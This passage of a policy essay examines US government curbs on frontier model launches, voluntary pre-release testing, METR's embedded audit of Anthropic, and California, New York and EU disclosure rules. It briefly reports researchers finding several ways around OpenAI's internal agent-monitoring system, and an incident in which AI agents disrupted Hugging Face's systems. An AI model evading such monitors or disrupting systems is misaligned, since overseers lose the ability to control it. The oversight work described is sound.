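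Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies intervention. If they adopted a scale like this, outsiders could at least check the next withdrawal against a published rule.

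### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked the company to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

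On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. The government had approved each one (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected such severe restrictions.

Nobody has reported that GPT-5.6 failed a test. The source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. That judgement may have rested on test results, since officials had previewed the model's abilities, but no such results are public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that in tests on web browsers, the most capable version found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" threshold in its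 safety framework. The company acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

CAISI then did more testing, while technical staff from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch, which took place two days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He may have meant fixes to flaws CAISI found, changes to the launch plan, or both. CAISI's tests could well have led to the clearance, but without the results or a list of changes, the only public evidence for this is that the tests came first.

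### Is the review still voluntary?

The administration insists that the review is voluntary. The June executive order says its review is not to be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". When Axios reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued that cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 would let companies comply without delaying releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

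Officials also have a reasonable case for taking a firm line. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the AI task force that Trump created in October, said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and another member of the task force, would rather enforce existing laws when something goes wrong than regulate products in advance, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. On this view, the action against Fable 5 was ordinary enforcement against a product already on sale, separate from the voluntary review. GPT-5.6 is harder to explain this way because the government intervened before the launch.

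In October, Michael made the official position harder to defend. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that he vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026) covers the same interview, in which Michael also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

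Some observers had expected something like this. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), a scholar who mostly welcomed the order warned on the day Trump signed it that the review could become "de facto" gatekeeping. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted that the order's section disclaiming mandatory licensing also created a benchmark that a mandatory system would need. The Brennan Center (2026) later suggested that the withdrawal of Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

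Critics on the left and right now describe the result as licensing, but they object to it for different reasons.

**Legal objections.** In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that Trump has taken control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government can act against a company without publishing criteria or reasons and offers no appeal, so the company has little to challenge in court. Transformer objects that the government used export law for a purpose it was not designed for.

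These arguments apply most clearly to Fable 5, where the government issued a binding order. OpenAI complied with a request, which officials can make without a statute. The request's legality is doubtful only if there was a threat behind it. Cato calls using such threats "jawboning", meaning that officials use the prospect of punishment to get an agreement they could not impose.

Some object that a president with this much discretion could reward friends and punish critics. Conner imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model but denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while a rival's goes on sale. Cato worries that officials could act against a model they consider "too woke", which would raise free-speech problems. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it acted against Fable 5, so a political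 motive is hard to rule out.

However, the government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. Its stronger argument is that secrecy would make any abuse hard to detect.

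**Safety objections.** The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. A developer can't design safeguards to meet a standard that does not exist. Transformer thinks that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but criticises the withdrawal of Fable 5 because it came after the release and did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law. It also argues that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

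Some of these critics have interests of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI lose sales when a launch is delayed. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the system "informal" licensing (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Page reported that he had recently left the Foundation for American Innovation for a job at OpenAI. That job gives him an interest in the matter, though it does not make him wrong.

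The government's power over AI models is closer to a veto than to licensing. It can use this power on models it considers dangerous, and has used it, or come close to using it, on two. Licence applicants can usually read the requirements, learn why they were refused and appeal, but Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these protections in June. The August framework has not made the rules any clearer to the public because the government has not published it, as Conner (2026) pointed out in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

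### What participation can show now

Anthropic had let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In June it reportedly refused a request to pause the release, rather than a test. None of these accounts describes a company that suffered for declining a test. But Michael threatened companies that do not "cooperate", which could easily include those that decline a test, and a company with a launch date to protect has little reason to take that risk.

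This changes what a high rate of participation means. Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies gave CAISI 50% of their in-scope models before June 2026 and 95% afterwards. Supporters of voluntary promises might count the rise as a success, but the threat of export controls could explain all of it. To isolate the effect of the promises, an outsider would need to know

**coverage with the promises and the threat − coverage with the threat alone**

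The 95% coverage doesn't show how much the promises added to the effect of the threat. They added nothing if the threat alone would have raised coverage to 95%, but 25 percentage points if it would have raised coverage only to 70%. Similarly, nearly everyone pays income tax when employers deduct it from their wages, but this doesn't show that people would pay it voluntarily.

High coverage would still be good for safety, since a test can find a flaw even if the company did not want the test. But it would not show that a government can rely on companies' promises without a threat behind them. For example, even if US coverage reached 95%, the British government could not assume that companies would give UK AISI the same access, because the UK has no comparable power over American developers.

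Evidence from before 12 June 2026 is more useful for judging whether companies keep their promises. When OpenAI and Anthropic fixed the flaws that CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025, no government had yet pulled an American model off the market. The companies may have hoped to avoid regulation or win government customers, but they were much freer to refuse. Their fixes are therefore better evidence that voluntary testing can work than full participation in late 2026 would be.

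Access that the US government does not demand can also help show why companies cooperate. If a company lets private evaluators publish freely, gives them six weeks or invites them to retest a fix, it is probably doing so for reasons other than fear of export controls. Testing by UK AISI is a less reliable comparison because the White House reportedly asked in September that new models be kept from the institute.

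The threat could also make the record of flaws less reliable. Amazon's report helped take a competitor's product off the market within days of its launch. A company that saw this might fix its own flaws faster, but it might also record fewer of them or be warier about which outsiders it lets in. If fewer flaws were reported after June, it would be hard to tell whether models had become safer or people had become more careful about what they reported.

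## Outside audits and legal reporting duties

Companies and governments chose to release most of the public evidence about voluntary testing. Audits and disclosure laws depend less on that choice. An auditor can compare a company's internal records with its public statements, and a law can require the company to disclose who tested its models and punish it for lying.

### The accord's first deadlines

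On 3 December 2026, President Trump's AI task force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord, and the White House then announced deadlines for parts of it. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

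Setting dates is progress, because the accord's published terms included none, but a company could meet the December deadline with controls that exist only as a plan. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review their compliance with the accord. The compliance review is new, since the accord had asked that committee to oversee the controls, but the reviewers are the company's own directors. Under the reported terms, the companies still decide the auditor's qualifications and access, and whether the auditor must publish.

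Anthropic appears to be the only one of the six to have named outside evaluators in connection with the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the pledge and announces that a team from METR has started work inside the company. The table draws on that post and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report. A dash marks terms that are not public or not settled.

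| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors get, for six METR staff | Donors | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | – | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | – | – | – |

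METR's team has company laptops and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The team can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic chose all of these evaluators. By its own standard, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research. Faculty is harder to judge because its parent company, Accenture, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell Claude to businesses.

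OpenAI does not seem to have named an auditor for the accord, but METR has already tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents. This work is very close to the auditor's role under the accord. At OpenAI, two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways around the system and found several. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

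Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not seem to have named anyone either. Google and Meta at least have some experience, since they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Who controls the auditor's report

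In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

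The companies fear that evaluators working inside one company will take its secrets to another. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but some of the secrets are also evidence of risk. For example, competitors would value knowing how fast a company's unreleased models are improving, but the public could use the same information to judge how soon more dangerous models may arrive.

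Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it keeps the right to approve their reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

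A company can influence a report without removing its findings. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted Hugging Face's systems, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation.

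METR's terms with Anthropic have improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. For a larger assessment published in November, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. The six embedded staff have the best terms of the three arrangements, but they have not yet published a report that would show how those terms work in practice.

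### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment is the best public example of what an auditor can learn. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, outsiders have less time to test each one.

METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, internal analyses and about 15 interviews. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR examined records and did not test the unreleased models, which it had not asked to use.

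Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI and were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it.

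Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these sets of assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Writing code 12 times faster may also not speed up research by as much, because a researcher may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

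The rest of the evidence is mostly secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR writes in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also wrote, "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work."

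McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it would also justify hiding almost anything that explains why a company is ahead. The public benchmark analysis is compatible with hardly any acceleration or with nearly a tripling, so METR's narrower conclusion depends heavily on evidence that readers cannot see. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can at least see where the redactions matter, because METR insisted on the right to disclose that.

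### The disagreement over the August risk report

METR also compared the private evidence with Anthropic's public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim to investors at the time.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that it was "plausible" the speed-up had already exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

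The difference between 1.97 and 2 would not normally matter, but Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at a doubling of the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. By the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

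In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the review and had not seen the unredacted report, wrote that the threshold had apparently been crossed by November. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

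METR may not have caused that change. An earlier version of the filing had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to disclose risks. But readers of the August report would have had no way to learn that the private version was less certain. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access after this criticism, possibly in response to it.

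None of this establishes whether Anthropic kept its promises about external testing, because METR was not asked to check them. METR's data included the dates on which unreleased models became available to most staff. If METR had also had the dates on which outside testers got each model, it could have calculated Anthropic's coverage in an afternoon and published it without revealing any findings.

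### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

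As under the Seoul commitments, a company can comply by reporting that it used no outsiders. The law also sets no minimum time or level of access for outside tests. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

The law still fixes two problems with the voluntary promises, late reports and misleading claims. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after launching the model in 2025, which would probably be illegal now. The law also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed an external test had taken place would now risk a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

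The company can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. METR negotiated similar terms in a contract with Anthropic.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require them for that model. The dispute shows that compliance can depend on wording the company writes itself. No penalty under SB 53 over external testing appears to be public.

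### Europe's code and New York's law

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further by making external evaluation the default. Companies that sign it agree that qualified independent evaluators will test each model that poses "systemic risk" before it goes on the European market. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Companies must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time.

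The code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

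The second exception is easier to abuse. A company could offer evaluators one week with the model, no fee and a veto over their report. Good evaluators might well refuse, and the company could then say that it had looked and found nobody. It would have to justify this to the EU's AI Office, which also receives any reports the evaluators produce. The AI Office could therefore compile a list of tested and untested models, which outsiders lack. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to deal with the risks.

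The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused. It still has to evaluate its models under the Act, but the Act does not insist that outsiders take part. The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

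**3% × €20 billion = €600 million**

while a single violation in California could cost it $1 million. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules, which is unsurprising after four months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the two laws' publication duties are now largely the same. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office may matter more than the fines, because its staff will have the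 job of reading what companies file.

### How audits and laws compare

The table applies the six measures of whether a company kept a testing promise. The audit column describes what an auditor with access like METR's could check, which is more than the accord requires.

| Measure | Audit | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers got access | Can confirm it from company records | Company must state the extent of outside involvement | Required, with two exceptions |
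| Access came before release | Can check the dates | Report due by release, but no test required | Required before release in the EU |
| Time and depth sufficed | Can interview both sides | Not covered | Must be "adequate"; 20 business days as a guide |
| Company acted on findings | Can compare findings with later changes | Company must follow its own framework | Company must keep risks acceptable and report to the AI Office |
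| Findings published | Depends on the contract | Summary, with redactions explained | Mostly to the AI Office |
| Promise changed behaviour | Can read launch plans from before and after | Can compare companies above and below the thresholds | Can compare signatories with Meta |

Audits are better than laws for answering questions that need internal evidence, particularly whether testers had enough time and whether the company fixed the problems they found. To establish whether a test took place at all, laws work better because they don't depend on a contract the company can renegotiate. The EU code is the only one of these arrangements that makes a company explain a missing test.

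Laws also help researchers compare developers just inside and just outside a rule's scope, because the companies did not choose SB 53's start date or its $500 million revenue threshold. However, few developers have revenue near that threshold, so the comparison may have to wait until more do.

### Objections to relying on auditors and laws

Auditors have the same reason as testers to avoid offending the companies that let them in. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and still got much deeper access in August, which partly eases this concern. But METR is funded by donations, and its reputation would make it awkward for a company to drop. A small firm that depended on one large client for most of its income would be in a much weaker position.

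A better reply comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), the regulator instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. Still, nothing in the accord prevents the six companies from copying the method by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

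There may also be too few qualified people. If each of the six signatories wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, and nobody could work at two companies at once, they would have less than a month to find 36 people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the staff who built them. The companies' proposed limits on working for competitors would make any shortage worse. Companies could divide the work, as Anthropic has done by giving SecureBio a single chapter on biological and chemical weapons. An ordinary auditing firm could probably check whether a tester got a model before launch, since that takes much less expertise than judging whether the test was any good.

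Fixed rules, such as thresholds based on computing power, can become outdated. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not drive Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's capability. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. It also lets companies update their own frameworks. This keeps the rules current, but it allows a company to weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A duty to publish each outside tester's name and access dates would become outdated much more slowly, because it does not depend on how anyone trains a model or measures its risks.
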